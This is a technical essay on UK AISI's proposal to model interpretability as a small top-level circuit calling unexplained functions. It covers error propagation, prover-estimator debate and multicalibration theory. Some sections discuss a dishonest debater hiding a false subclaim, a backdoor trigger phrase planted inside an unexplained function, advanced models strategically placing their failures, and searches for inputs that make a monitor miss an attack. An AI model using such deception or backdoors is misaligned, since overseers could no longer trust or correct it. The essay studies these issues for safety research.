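The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. One of the open problems in its research agenda, described in UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, is "small circuits on top of heuristic functions". The problem concerns future interpretability methods that might explain a model at a high level but leave some of its subprocesses unexplained. UK AISI suggests modelling this situation as a small top-level circuit that calls unexplained functions.

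Hopefully, many safety tools have this structure. A lie detector, for example, might apply a simple rule to a few features that nobody fully understands. If theorists could prove what such a rule can achieve given only limited knowledge of the features, they could tell which tools will work. They might also learn which changes to a model or tool would make the tool's results more trustworthy.

UK AISI says the same framing has already succeeded in differential privacy and statistical fairness, but doesn't explain how in its agenda. In differential privacy, the clearest parallel is probably composition, which gives a bound for a whole program without anyone having to inspect the private analyses it calls. For other uses of small circuits, UK AISI cites two 2022 papers by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. One is probably *Beyond Bernoulli* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2022). It builds on *Outcome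 Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020), which counts a predictor as good enough if no efficient test can tell real outcomes from outcomes generated with its predictions.

The agenda poses these questions:

- Which settings in AI safety fit the model?
- Would existing results on the difficulty of detecting backdoors change if the top-level circuit had to be small?
- Is there a version of the model in which someone can find the inputs that would make an AI system misbehave, in a way that isn't trivial?
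- Could susceptibilities, which measure how a model responds to small changes in its data, show what change in training would produce a given change in behaviour?

The agenda contains no theorem about interpretability in this model, and a limited search found no later work that pursues the proposal. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of the 60 projects supported in the Alignment Project's first funding round, and none of the three is about small circuits. The rest of this section is therefore mostly elementary reasoning about the model, with one developed example from another part of alignment research.

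### The model and its assumptions

Write the network as

$$f(x)=C\big(h_1(x),\dots,h_k(x)\big),$$

where $C$ is the small, known top-level circuit and each $h_i$ is an unexplained function. In the mail model, $k=2$ and $C$ is the AND. To use her explanation, the researcher replaces each $h_i$ with a stand-in $g_i$, something she understands or can at least measure, such as a person's judgement of whether a message is urgent. She then predicts $C(g_1(x),\dots,g_k(x))$.

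Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of inputs on which $g_i$ and $h_i$ disagree. Each disagreement is an error in her stand-in if she wants to know what the model does. If she instead wants to know whether the model does its job, and the person's judgement is right, it is an error in the network's function, but the arithmetic is the same.

One of the model's three assumptions is that nothing bypasses $C$. If the network also flags anything from the managing director by a separate route, the explanation will be wrong about some of those messages even if both stand-ins are perfect. If a share $\beta$ of messages takes such a route, this can add up to $\beta$ to the error. Published circuits often have such bypasses. The indirect-object circuit works only with the MLPs left in place, and circuits built from sparse autoencoders need error nodes, which carry whatever the features fail to reconstruct.

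Another assumption is that the functions behave on new inputs as they did on the sample. The network's parameters stay fixed after training, so each $h_i$ remains the same function, but its error rate depends on the mail. A 2% error rate in January is weak evidence of the rate in August if the firm has since opened an office in Lisbon, which may change the mail it receives.

Finally, $k$ has to be small. With ten yes-or-no functions, $C$ has 1,024 possible inputs, and the researcher can check them all. With forty, it has about a trillion. More functions also mean more places for an error to start.

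Even when all three assumptions hold, the model may be uninformative, because any network fits it if $h_1$ is the entire network and $C$ passes on the result. This resembles the lookup table in the proof by Sutter and colleagues, where the map did the computation that the researcher credited to the network. A small $C$ is informative only if the functions it calls do clearly less than the whole network and she can check each of them separately.

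### How errors reach the output

Suppose each function is wrong on 2% of inputs. The output's error rate depends on the circuit, the values the functions should have returned, and whether their errors coincide. The table compares independent errors with the worst possible arrangement of errors at the same 2% rate per function.

| Top-level circuit | Correct values | Output wrong, independent errors | Output wrong, worst case |
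|---|---|---|---|
| AND of two | both 1 | 3.96% | 4% |
| AND of two | both 0 | 0.04% | 2% |
| XOR of ten | any | 16.8% | 20% |
| Majority of eleven | all the same | 3 in 100 million | 3.7% |
| Majority of eleven | six against five | 10.4% | 12% |

The AND is the easiest case. Its output can be wrong only if at least one input is wrong, and the two error rates add up to 4%, so it is wrong at most 4% of the time. The rate is close to that limit on urgent messages from clients, where either error removes the flag. On non-urgent messages from strangers, the output is wrong only if both functions fail on the same message.

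In an XOR, any single error changes the output and a second error changes it back. With independent errors at a rate $\varepsilon$, the output is wrong with probability

$$\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^k}{2}.$$

For ten functions, the error rate is $(1-0.96^{10})/2$, or 16.8%. For a hundred it is 49%, so the explanation predicts the output barely better than chance, even though each of its parts is 98% accurate.

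The majority of eleven behaves very differently when all eleven functions should agree. At least six have to be wrong before the output changes, and the chance of six or more independent errors is

$$\sum_{j=6}^{11}\binom{11}{j}\,0.02^{j}\,0.98^{11-j}\approx 2.7\times 10^{-8}.$$

If the errors aren't independent, the majority can fail on up to 3.7% of inputs. Eleven functions that are each wrong on 2% of inputs make an average of 0.22 errors per input, and the majority fails only when at least six functions are wrong, so the limit is $0.22/6$. The majority reaches this limit if errors always occur in groups of exactly six, with the members of each group chosen at random.

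The same vote is fragile when the correct values are split six to five, because one error on the larger side can change the result. A majority vote therefore makes a circuit robust only if the inputs usually agree by a wide margin.

### What correlation takes away

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, define a measure that captures the worst-case column. Let $z$ be the correct values of the inputs to $C$, and let $z'$ be a random set of values in which each input is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The errors may be correlated in any way. The circuit is $\rho$-stable at $z$ if, for every $\varepsilon$ and every such $z'$,

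$$\Pr\big[C(z')\ne C(z)\big]\;\le\;\rho\,\varepsilon .$$

A smaller $\rho$ means lower sensitivity. For the rows of the table, the smallest possible values are 2, 1, 10, 11/6 and 6. (This stability concerns errors in a circuit's inputs, and is a different property from the stability of a tool.)

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the smallest $\rho$ equals the fractional block sensitivity. To calculate it, we list every group of inputs that changes the output when all its members are wrong. We then give each group a weight, making the total weight as large as possible while the weights of the groups containing any one input add up to at most 1. In the unanimous majority of eleven, there are 462 groups of six, and each input belongs to 252 of them. Giving each of these groups a weight of $1/252$ makes the total $462/252$, or $11/6$.

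The paper's example is a claim that most published studies support a drug. If two thirds of the studies support it, critics would have to overturn a quarter of those to remove the majority, so $\rho=4$. If each supporting study has a 1% chance of being badly flawed, the claim about the majority has at most a 4% chance of failing, even if the flaws share a cause.

Low sensitivity therefore gives some protection even when errors are correlated, but not much. Eleven functions that should all agree can still produce a majority that is wrong almost twice as often as any one of them. The figure of 3 in 100 million assumes that the functions err independently, and even a small correlation can make it far too low. Suppose that one error in twenty has a cause that all eleven functions share, such as a message in a language that none of them handles. That cause makes the majority wrong on one message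 in a thousand, which is about 37,000 times the rate calculated under independence.

Correlation between errors sometimes helps. If all ten inputs to the XOR are wrong at once, the errors cancel and the output is correct. If the two functions in the mail model fail on the same urgent messages from clients, the firm loses 2% of those flags instead of 4%. Correlation does the most damage to circuits that rely on redundancy, because they work only if some functions are right when others fail.

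Functions inside one network are unlikely to make independent errors. They were trained on the same data and often read from the same earlier layers, so a message that causes an error in one is likely to cause errors in others. In its agenda, UK AISI lists a similar difficulty as a separate research problem: several pieces of evidence from an AI system may look independent but come from a single source. It adds that human judges' errors are also strongly correlated, so hiring more judges to check the functions wouldn't necessarily help.

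The researcher can look for strong correlation by labelling a sample of 1,000 messages and counting how often two functions fail on the same one. She should find about 20 errors for each function. But if a shared cause of errors affects one message in a thousand, she should expect only one such message in the sample and could easily miss it. She couldn't confirm an error rate of 3 in 100 million by sampling, so to claim a rate that low, she needs a reason to believe that the errors are independent.

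An AI system might also influence where its errors fall. In the post introducing its alignment research agenda, UK AISI notes that standard learning theory treats the few remaining failures as random, but that in the worst case for safety, an advanced model controls them strategically. For such a model, only the last column of the table is safe to rely on.

### Prover-estimator debate

The agenda's one example of small circuits in alignment research comes from work on debate, a proposed way of training AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. One system argues for an answer and another looks for flaws. In a recursive debate, the first system splits its claim into subclaims, the second picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until they reach a subclaim simple enough for a person to judge.

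A dishonest debater can exploit this by choosing subclaims so that a false one is hard to find. Suppose that $x$ is the product of two large primes, and the debater claims that $x$ is prime. Both systems can run a fast test showing that it isn't. But the debater divides the possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of $x$. At least one of these subclaims is false, and finding it means factoring $x$, which no known method can do quickly for large numbers. The opponent has to guess, and usually picks a true subclaim. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it also arose in earlier experiments with debate.

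Brown-Cohen and colleagues get around it by giving the opponent a different job. The opponent becomes an estimator that only assigns probabilities, and the first system, the prover, has to find the errors in them:

1. The prover claims an answer to a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the question into $q$ subquestions, with a known rule for combining their answers.
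3. The estimator gives a probability for each of the $2^q$ possible combinations of answers.
4. A trusted program draws one combination at random from these probabilities and applies the rule. The prover gains if the result differs from the earlier probability in the direction it named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. The prover chooses a subquestion, and the process repeats. In the last round, human judgement replaces the random draw.

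The combining rule is the top-level circuit, and the answers to the subquestions are the unexplained functions. Suppose the estimator first gives the main question a 90% chance of being true, then gives the subquestions probabilities that imply only 60% for the main question. If the prover said the first estimate was too high, it gains an average of 0.3 times that round's weight. The estimator gains the same amount if the prover said the estimate was too low.

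The prover no longer benefits from the false claim about the prime. If exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and neither system can identify it, the estimator can give each one a 10% chance of being false. These probabilities imply that $x$ isn't prime, which matches the estimator's answer to the main question. To gain anything, the prover has to choose a subclaim where the estimate is far from the truth. It will probably choose a true one, where the estimate of 90% is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover uses the same strategy in the next round, the error shrinks to one percentage point.

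### Probabilities that the prover can't fault

In the general case, a false argument fails for a similar reason. For any strategy of the prover, some estimator gives probabilities that the prover can't distinguish from the truth, on average over the questions. This is a form of outcome indistinguishability. The estimator may be badly wrong about particular subquestions, but the prover can't reliably tell where or in which direction, so it gains almost nothing by challenging the estimates.

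The estimator is itself a small circuit that calls functions it doesn't explain, because it consults the prover at each step. The proof builds it by correcting a first guess:

1. Treat all $2^q$ combinations of answers as equally likely.
2. Look for a test, using a few calls to the prover, that separates the current probabilities from the truth by at least $\delta$.
3. If there is one, shift the probabilities in the direction that reduces the difference.
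4. Repeat until no such test remains, which takes at most on the order of $2^q/\delta^2$ corrections.

Nobody can run this procedure on a hard question, because step 2 requires the true answers. It proves that a fairly small estimator exists, and training would have to find one. In the final theorem, for questions of length $n$, a debate of depth $d$ and an allowed error $\eta$ in the prover's total reward, the circuit's size is at most a constant multiple of

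$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2}.$$

The factor $2^{3q}$ is 64 for two subquestions and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is computationally feasible only if $k$ is small, as assumed. UK AISI suspects that any proof of this kind needs an exponential-time step, and asks researchers to prove that the step is necessary or find a way to avoid it.

### Why an honest prover needs a stable argument

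The main theorem has two halves. Soundness limits what a prover can gain by giving wrong answers, and completeness guarantees a reward to an honest one. If the prover answers a share $a$ of the questions correctly, there is an estimator of the stated size that holds its expected reward to at most

$$\frac{a}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta .$$

If an honest prover can answer all the subquestions and its combining rules are all $\rho$-stable, it can expect at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ against any estimator. This guarantee may not hold if the conditions fail on even a small share of questions.

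Sensitivity at the top of an argument makes training harder even when the argument is correct. With $\rho=2$ and $d=3$, the honest prover can expect at least 0.0625. A prover that is right 80% of the time gets at most $0.05+\eta$, so training can distinguish the two if $\eta$ is well below 0.0125. With $\rho=4$, the difference shrinks to about 0.0008, so the estimator must be sixteen times as precise, which multiplies the bound on its size by 256.

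To see why completeness needs stability, take a true claim that requires all ten of its subclaims to be true. A dishonest estimator assigns the main claim zero probability and treats exactly one subclaim as false, with each equally likely to be the false one. These probabilities are consistent, and each subclaim's is only ten percentage points too low, so the honest prover can show only a small error in any one subclaim. An honest estimator gave exactly the same probabilities in the example with the prime. The protocol therefore can't distinguish a correct but fragile argument from an obfuscated one, so it rejects both.

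If the rules are $\rho$-stable, this escape closes. Small errors about the subclaims can then account for only a limited error about the main claim, and the weight of the rewards grows by a factor of $\rho$ each round to compensate for what remains. Adding up the rounds, an estimator whose first probability is off by $e$ ends up worse off than an honest one by at least

$$\left(\frac{1}{\rho^{d}}-\frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}\right)e .$$

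Soundness doesn't depend on stability, because it never requires anyone to win with a fragile argument. If a developer were wrong about stability, they would reject some correct answers but wouldn't make false ones more rewarding.

Three of the co-authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, and the version of the paper dated 23 July 2026 includes the correction. The earlier definition of stability limited changes in the conditional probability of each subclaim, given the answers to others. The corrected one limits changes in its marginal probability, the chance that the subclaim is true when considered alone. Each of the ten subclaims has a 10% chance of being false when considered alone, but if the first nine are true, the tenth is certainly false. The earlier definition therefore leaves out this case, although the prover sees only ten small errors. Some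 of the debate questions in the Alignment Project's agenda still refer to that definition.

The result applies only partly to interpretability. A prover can look for another way to divide its argument, and needs only one stable division that it can defend. The researcher has to work with the top-level circuit that training produced. If that circuit is an XOR of ten functions, she can't replace it with a majority vote, but she can still calculate its $\rho$ before deciding how accurately she needs to know the functions. Debate's guarantees are also averages over a distribution of questions, so the outcome could still be badly wrong on a rare question. Whether instability is common in real arguments is an empirical question, and UK AISI lists testing it among the experiments it would like to see.

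### Backdoors below a small circuit

Theorists have proved that, in some settings, someone can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect before its trigger appears in an input. UK AISI asks whether this is still true when the top level of the model has to be a small circuit. It may not be, because most encryption techniques require large circuits. If hiding a trigger takes something like encryption, a circuit of a few gates may be too small to do it.

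However, the unexplained functions can be as large as the rest of the network. Suppose someone alters from_client so that it also returns 1 for any message containing a secret phrase. The AND and all results on mail without the phrase stay the same. The researcher's explanation would pass all her tests, and the backdoor would be in a part she had agreed not to explain. An assumption about the size of $C$ can't rule this out. To change the hardness results, theorists would probably also have to restrict the functions, for instance by limiting their size or assuming that an independent stand-in is available for each.

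A small top level would still limit what the backdoor can do. If nothing bypasses the AND, a trigger in from_client can get a stranger's message flagged only when the message also registers as urgent. An attacker who wanted every message with the phrase flagged would need to alter both functions. The researcher would also know which signals to monitor. She could have a clerk check the sender of a few flagged messages each day, and might notice the backdoor after someone uses it. That would help the firm, but much less than detecting the backdoor in advance.

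### Eliciting bad contexts

The agenda connects the small-circuit model with a problem from *Eliciting Bad Contexts* (Irving, Bloom and Korbak, 2025). A model behaves well in some context A, but in a related context B it would have inserted a vulnerability into a program or lied. The model also in some sense "knows" this, meaning that it would say so if it were honest. The problem is to find B given A. A candidate is easy to check by running the model on it and looking at the output. Irving, Bloom and Korbak think that finding B will probably require access to the model's internals, and they write that no existing approach works yet.

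A solution would have several uses. A developer who relies on one AI system to monitor another could search for inputs that make the monitor miss an attack. In debate training, a system might avoid a strong counterargument so that training never reinforces it, and the developer could search for that counterargument. UK AISI hopes the method could also generate training data realistic enough for good behaviour in training to carry over to real use. The problem is narrower than explaining a whole network, so it is a natural target for tools that explain only the top level.

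With a small top-level circuit, the researcher can split the search into two parts. She first works out which combinations of values make $C$ produce the bad output. With ten yes-or-no functions, there are at most 1,024 combinations to check. She then has to find an input on which the functions take one of the bad combinations. In the mail model, the bad outcome is that a client's emergency gets no flag. She can tell from the AND that this happens only when $u=0$ or $c=0$, but not which emergencies leave $u$ at 0.

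The second part can be as hard as the original problem. If one ordinary message in a million produces the bad combination, she can find an example by running the model on a few million messages, so the circuit helps her little. If the combination is too rare to turn up in a sample, she has to work backwards through functions she doesn't understand, and a function that contains something like encryption could make this infeasible. The agenda's requirement that the search succeed "in a nontrivial way" presumably refers to a setting between these extremes, where sampling fails but limited knowledge of the functions is enough.

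Bloom suggests a way to attempt the second part on real models. Researchers would first look for a direction in the model's activations that produces the unwanted behaviour when amplified. They would then look for text that activates this direction. Running the model on many natural inputs may turn up text that has little to do with context A, and optimising an input directly may produce gibberish. *ContextBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that modify text to elicit a feature or behaviour, scores both how strongly the text elicits it and how fluent the text is. Existing methods struggled to do well on both. *ContextBench* improved the balance by adding a language model or a diffusion model to a method that edits text token by token.

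Jailbreaks make it hard to say what counts as success. Someone with enough computing power can make almost any current model produce almost any output, so a bad context often exists even for a model with no hidden tendency to misbehave. A commenter on the post pointed to estimates that controlling the numbers that represent a single token is enough to dictate about 124 tokens of output half the time. Irving, Bloom and Korbak think there is still a meaningful difference between a jailbreak and a context in which the model would misbehave of its own accord, but they don't have a definition. Without one, a tool that returns a bad context for every model could be working perfectly or only finding jailbreaks.

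## What fairness theory says about the unexplained functions

The researcher studying the mail model may never find a stand-in for `urgent` that agrees with it on every message. A more modest aim is to find one whose mistakes no test in a chosen collection can detect. Researchers in algorithmic fairness have pursued that aim since 2017 for programs that predict what will happen to people. Their results partly carry over to unexplained functions, because the results hold regardless of how the outcomes arise.

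### A score that has to be right for many groups

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants by how likely they are to repay. The scores should at least be calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the applicants who score 0.8 repay. A calibrated score can still be unfair to a group. If 95% of the applicants from one district would repay, the bank can score them all at 0.8 and stay calibrated, as long as it also gives 0.8 to enough applicants from elsewhere who are less than 80% likely to repay.

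Checking a few groups separately doesn't fix this, because groups overlap. Suppose that 80% of applicants repay whatever their sex or age, that the four groups below are equally large, and that the bank gives these scores:

| | Under 30 | 30 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Men | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The average score is 0.8 for women, men, applicants under 30 and older applicants, so all four checks pass, even though young women and older men get scores that are too low.

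*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), by Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum, proposed that a predictor should be right for every group in a large collection. The collection can contain every group that a small program can pick out, including groups nobody has thought to name. If the groups are large enough, such a predictor always exists and is only slightly more complex than the programs that pick out the groups, however complicated the real outcomes are.

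Let $p^*(x)$ be the true probability of the outcome for case $x$, let $p(x)$ be the predicted one, and let $S(x)$ be 1 if $x$ belongs to group $S$ and 0 otherwise. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, define two versions of the requirement. A predictor is multiaccurate if, for every group $S$ in the collection,

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[S(x)\,(p^*(x)-p(x))\big]\Big|\le\varepsilon .$$

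It is multicalibrated if this also holds among the cases that receive the same prediction $v$:

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[S(x)\,(p^*(x)-p(x))\;\big|\;p(x)=v\big]\Big|\le\varepsilon ,$$

for every group and every value $v$ that enough cases receive.

A predictor can be multiaccurate without being multicalibrated, even in a population of two people. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (Dwork, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which each person's outcome is the toss of a fair coin, the predictor assigns 0 to one person and 1 to the other, and the only group in the collection is everybody. The average prediction and the average outcome are both 1/2, so the predictor is multiaccurate with zero error. But the person with a prediction of 1 has the outcome only half the time, so the predictor is far from multicalibrated. Predicting 1/2 for both people would fix this.

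Papers differ on whether the error must be small at every prediction or only on average over the predictions. The same 2023 paper constructs a predictor that passes the averaged version almost perfectly but is badly wrong about some group in the collection at nearly every prediction. The group is small and differs from one prediction to the next, so the total error for any one group stays small. Certifying fairness would require the stricter version.

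### Real and simulated outcomes

Both definitions refer to $p^*(x)$, which nobody can observe. A person either repays a particular loan or doesn't, and we see only that one outcome. When the data are coarse, we can read the probability as a share, such as the share of patients with a certain tumour who survive for five years. But if the data include each patient's whole genome, no two patients are alike, so there is no share to measure.

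Dwork and colleagues avoid the problem in their 2020 paper on outcome indistinguishability by comparing outcomes instead of probabilities. For each case $x$, they draw a simulated outcome $\tilde o$, which is 1 with probability $p(x)$ and 0 otherwise. A distinguisher $A$ is a test that receives a case and an outcome, possibly with some information about the predictor, and accepts or rejects. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a collection of distinguishers if, for every $A$ in it,

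$$\Big|\Pr\big[A(x,o^*;p)\text{ accepts}\big]-\Pr\big[A(x,\tilde o;p)\text{ accepts}\big]\Big|\le\varepsilon ,$$

where $o^*$ is the real outcome.

A predictor can satisfy this and be wrong about every case. Suppose the outcome is certain for half the population and impossible for the other half, but no efficient program can tell which half a person belongs to. Predicting 1/2 for everyone then passes every efficient test, even though each prediction is off by 1/2. This is encouraging because an unexplained function may be deterministic and very complicated and still have a simple simulator, a function whose random outputs stand in for the real ones.

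Multiaccuracy is the version in which the distinguishers receive only the case $x$ and the outcome. For any group $S$, one distinguisher is the test that accepts when $x$ is in $S$ and the outcome is 1. The difference between its acceptance rates on real and simulated outcomes equals the multiaccuracy error for $S$. Conversely, any test defines two groups, the cases it accepts when the outcome is 1 and the cases it accepts when the outcome is 0. If the predictor is accurate on both groups, the test accepts real and simulated outcomes at the same rate.

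A predictor with these properties is also useful for decisions its builders did not anticipate. Suppose that $p$ is calibrated to within $\varepsilon_1$ and multiaccurate to within $\varepsilon_2$ for a collection of decision rules. The user can assign any loss between 0 and 1 to each combination of action and outcome. Choosing the best action according to $p$ then gives an average loss at most $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$ higher than that of the best rule in the collection. The 2023 paper by Dwork and colleagues gives a short proof. On simulated outcomes drawn from $p$, acting on $p$ is optimal by construction. Calibration ensures that these actions have about the same average loss on real outcomes, and multiaccuracy ensures the same for each rule in the collection.

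If the firm had such a predictor for whether a message needs an answer within the hour, it could set its own threshold. If a missed emergency is fifty times as bad as a needless interruption, the firm should flag any message with a probability above 1/51, or about 2%. If that ratio changed, it would only have to change the threshold.

### Four levels of access

How hard it is to pass the tests depends on what they may use. Dwork and colleagues describe a medical board that audits a program for predicting whether patients will survive for five years. The board receives patients' files with outcomes, and has to say whether the outcomes are real or simulated from the program's predictions. It may have one of four levels of access:

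1. **No access:** the board receives only the files and the outcomes.
2. **Sample access:** it also receives the program's prediction for each patient in the files.
3. **Oracle access:** it can ask for predictions for patients of its own choosing, for example one who differs from a real patient only in age.
4. **Code access:** it can read the program itself.

The first level is equivalent to multiaccuracy and the second to multicalibration, up to small changes in the collection and in $\varepsilon$. In the two-person example, a board whose only test looks at the outcome gets fair coin tosses whether the outcomes are real or simulated. Once it also receives the predictions, it will find real outcomes of 1 paired with predictions of 0, which the simulation never produces.

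### Building a simulator

The proof that such predictors exist is a procedure for finding one. It starts with a guess and corrects it, much like the construction of the estimator in prover-estimator debate:

1. Predict 1/2 for every case.
2. Search the collection for a test that separates real from simulated outcomes by more than $\varepsilon$.
3. If there is none, stop.
4. Otherwise, move the predictions a small step in the direction that the test indicates, and go back to step 2.

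The "direction" is the function $a(x)=A(x,1)-A(x,0)$, where $A(x,o)$ is 1 if the test accepts and 0 if it rejects. The function $a$ equals 1 where the test accepts only an outcome of 1, −1 where it accepts only an outcome of 0, and 0 where the outcome makes no difference. The test's advantage is $\mathbb{E}[a(x)(p^*(x)-p(x))]$, and if this is negative, we can flip the sign of $a$. Step 4 replaces $p$ with $p+\varepsilon a$, setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

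The number of rounds is limited because each correction brings the predictions closer to the truth:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p^*-p-\varepsilon a)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(p^*-p)^2\big]-2\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big[a(p^*-p)\big]+\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}[a^2].$$

The advantage exceeds $\varepsilon$ and $a^2$ is at most 1, so each correction reduces the squared error by more than $\varepsilon^2$. The squared error starts at no more than 1/4 and can't go below 0, so there are fewer than $1/(4\varepsilon^2)$ corrections, no matter how complicated the real outcomes are. If $\varepsilon=0.1$, there are fewer than 25.

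Suppose that a fifth of the firm's mail contains the word "today" and that `urgent` returns 1 on 90% of those messages. The researcher sets $\varepsilon=0.05$, and her only test accepts messages that contain "today" and have an output of 1. Her first simulator predicts 0.5, so the test has an advantage of $0.2\times(0.9-0.5)=0.08$. Three corrections raise the prediction for these messages to 0.65, the advantage falls to 0.05, and the procedure stops. The simulator is still off by 25 percentage points on messages with "today". In general, the error within a group can be as large as $\varepsilon$ divided by the group's share of the population, so a guarantee for a small group needs a very small $\varepsilon$.

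The finished simulator consists mainly of the tests that succeeded along the way. If each test is a circuit with at most $s$ gates, a simulator for the first two levels of access needs only

$$O(s/\varepsilon^2)$$

gates. Oracle access is much more expensive. If a test can query the predictor $q$ times, the next version of the predictor has to contain the test together with $q$ copies of the current version. The size grows by a factor of about $q$ each round, and the bound becomes

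$$s\cdot q^{\,O(1/\varepsilon^2)} .$$

With ten queries per test and 25 rounds, the factor is about $10^{25}$. For code access, where the tests may grow with the program's length, the bound is $d^{\,2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}}$ for cases described by $d$ bits. None of these bounds depends on how complex the real outcomes are, but only $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ is small enough to be practical.

Dwork and colleagues prove that some growth of this kind is unavoidable at the oracle level, under a plausible assumption about how long it takes to count cliques (groups of nodes in a network that are all connected to one another). Their proof divides the population into parts whose outcomes follow functions $f_1,f_2,\dots$, each harder to compute than the one before. A test that takes little compute can check a predictor's answers on $f_2$ by querying the same predictor for values of $f_1$, then its answers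 on $f_3$ by querying it for values of $f_2$, and so on. A predictor that passes all these tests must compute the hardest function in the series on most inputs.

They conclude that auditors should have at least query access to the algorithms they inspect, including the risk scores that American courts use. With the same amount of computation, an auditor who can query the algorithm can run much stronger tests than one who has only a file of past predictions. But the proof relies on outcomes designed to make queries useful, so it doesn't measure how much an auditor would gain with an ordinary risk score.

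### Simulating the mail model's functions

No theorem in this literature is about interpretability, so applying them to the mail model is only an illustration. The network's function `urgent` takes the place of the real outcomes, and the simulator the researcher builds takes the place of the predictor. She is better placed than the bank, which has to wait for loans to fall due, because she can run the network on as many messages as she likes and observe every output.

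She can build one simulator for `urgent` and another for `from_client`, and feed their random outputs into the AND, but the resulting circuit can behave very differently from the model. Suppose that each function returns 1 on half the messages, that the two always agree, and that no test can predict from the text which half a message belongs to. Then a simulator that returns 1 with probability 1/2 is perfect for each function. Yet the model flags half of all messages, while the simulated circuit flags only a quarter, because the two simulators' outputs are independent and are both 1 only a quarter of the time. If the top-level circuit were an XOR, the model would never flag anything and the simulation would flag half the messages.

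No test of a single function could have revealed the problem. The researcher can fix it by simulating both functions together, with one probability for each of the four possible pairs of outputs. In this case, the simulator should return (1, 1) and (0, 0) with probability 1/2 each and never return the other two.

A small top-level circuit helps at this point, because "the message is in group $S$ and $C$ returns 1" is then a cheap test to add to the collection. If the joint simulator passes it, then

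$$\Big|\Pr[x\in S,\ f(x)=1]-\Pr[x\in S,\ C(\tilde o_1,\dots,\tilde o_k)=1]\Big|\le\varepsilon ,$$

where $f$ is the model, provided that nothing bypasses $C$, and $\tilde o_1,\dots,\tilde o_k$ are the simulated outputs. The researcher would get approximately the right rate of flags for every group in the collection.

She could get the same rates with less work by simulating the flag itself, which has only two values. The joint simulator is worth the extra work if she also wants to know what would happen with a different top-level circuit, for instance if the firm replaced the AND with an OR.

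That cost rises quickly with the number of functions, because $k$ yes-or-no functions have $\ell=2^k$ joint outcomes. The sample bounds in the 2023 paper by Dwork and colleagues show where the trouble comes from. The number of rounds grows only with $\ln\ell/\varepsilon^2$, which is proportional to $k$. Their bound on the number of samples for multicalibration, however, contains the factor $(4/\varepsilon)^{\ell-1}$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and leaving out constants, the figures are:

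| Functions | Joint outcomes | Rounds | Factor in the sample bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 69 | 40 |
| 2 | 4 | 139 | 64,000 |
| 3 | 8 | 208 | 160 billion |
| 4 | 16 | 277 | $10^{24}$ |

The factor arises because a prediction is now a list of $\ell$ probabilities, and multicalibration lets a test treat each possible list differently, even after rounding. Multiaccuracy doesn't need this factor. With a million tests and ten functions, its bound is about a million messages, again ignoring constants, and the researcher could run that many through the network. Low-degree multicalibration lies between the two. Its tests can use the predictions only through products of a few probabilities, and its sample bound also grows modestly with $k$. These are upper bounds, so a better algorithm might need fewer samples, but any simulator that lists a probability for every joint outcome has to handle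 $2^k$ probabilities.

Tests that examine many messages at once cause far less trouble than functions that share a message. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) shows that if a test receives $m$ independently drawn messages with their labels, replacing all the real labels with simulated ones changes its acceptance rate by at most $2m\delta$, where $\delta$ is the simulator's error on the single-message tests obtained by fixing the test's other inputs. For 20 messages and $\delta=0.001$, the change is at most 4 percentage points. The proof replaces one label at a time, which works because the messages are independent. It doesn't apply to the outputs of `urgent` and `from_client` on the same message, because those outputs are not independent.

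### How small a simulator can be

Cryptographers had already encountered the problem of simulating several hidden bits together. Suppose a device leaks a few bits about a secret. The leakage simulation lemma describes when someone can fake these bits so well that no test in a given collection distinguishes them from the real ones, which makes the leak harmless against those tests. Dwork and colleagues observe that this is the same problem as building a predictor for the no-access level, with the leaked bits as the outcome. The outputs of $k$ unexplained functions would be $k$ leaked bits.

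The connection is useful because cryptographers had already proved a lower bound on how many times a simulator must call the tests, if it uses them only by running them. The bound is on the order of $\ell/\varepsilon^2$ calls, or roughly 100,000 for ten functions and $\varepsilon=0.1$. This is consistent with the upper bound on rounds, because in each round the construction has to run a test on all $\ell$ possible outcomes. The lower bound assumes that a simulator working on input $x$ runs the tests only on $x$. All the algorithms reviewed in the 2023 paper satisfy this assumption, but a better one might not.

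Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan's 2009 regularity lemma is essentially the existence theorem for multiaccurate predictors, proved years before the fairness literature began. They also gave a different reason for thinking that a simulator must be bigger than the tests it passes. They showed that for any simulator size, there is a slightly more complex function that no simulator of that size can predict noticeably better than chance. A test only slightly larger than the simulator can compute this function and compare the answer with the label, so every simulator of that size fails the test.

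In *Supersimulators* (2025), a paper that they later absorbed into their work on property testing, Dwork and Tankala found a way around this argument. The counterexample works only because the hard function comes after the simulator's size. If the function comes first, one can choose a size that suits it. For every function $g$ on $n$ bits, every exponent $c$ and every $\varepsilon$, there is a size

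$$s\;\in\;\big[\,n,\;n^{\,c^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}}\big]$$

and a simulator of that size that passes all tests of size up to $s^c$. The simulator can therefore be much smaller than the tests.

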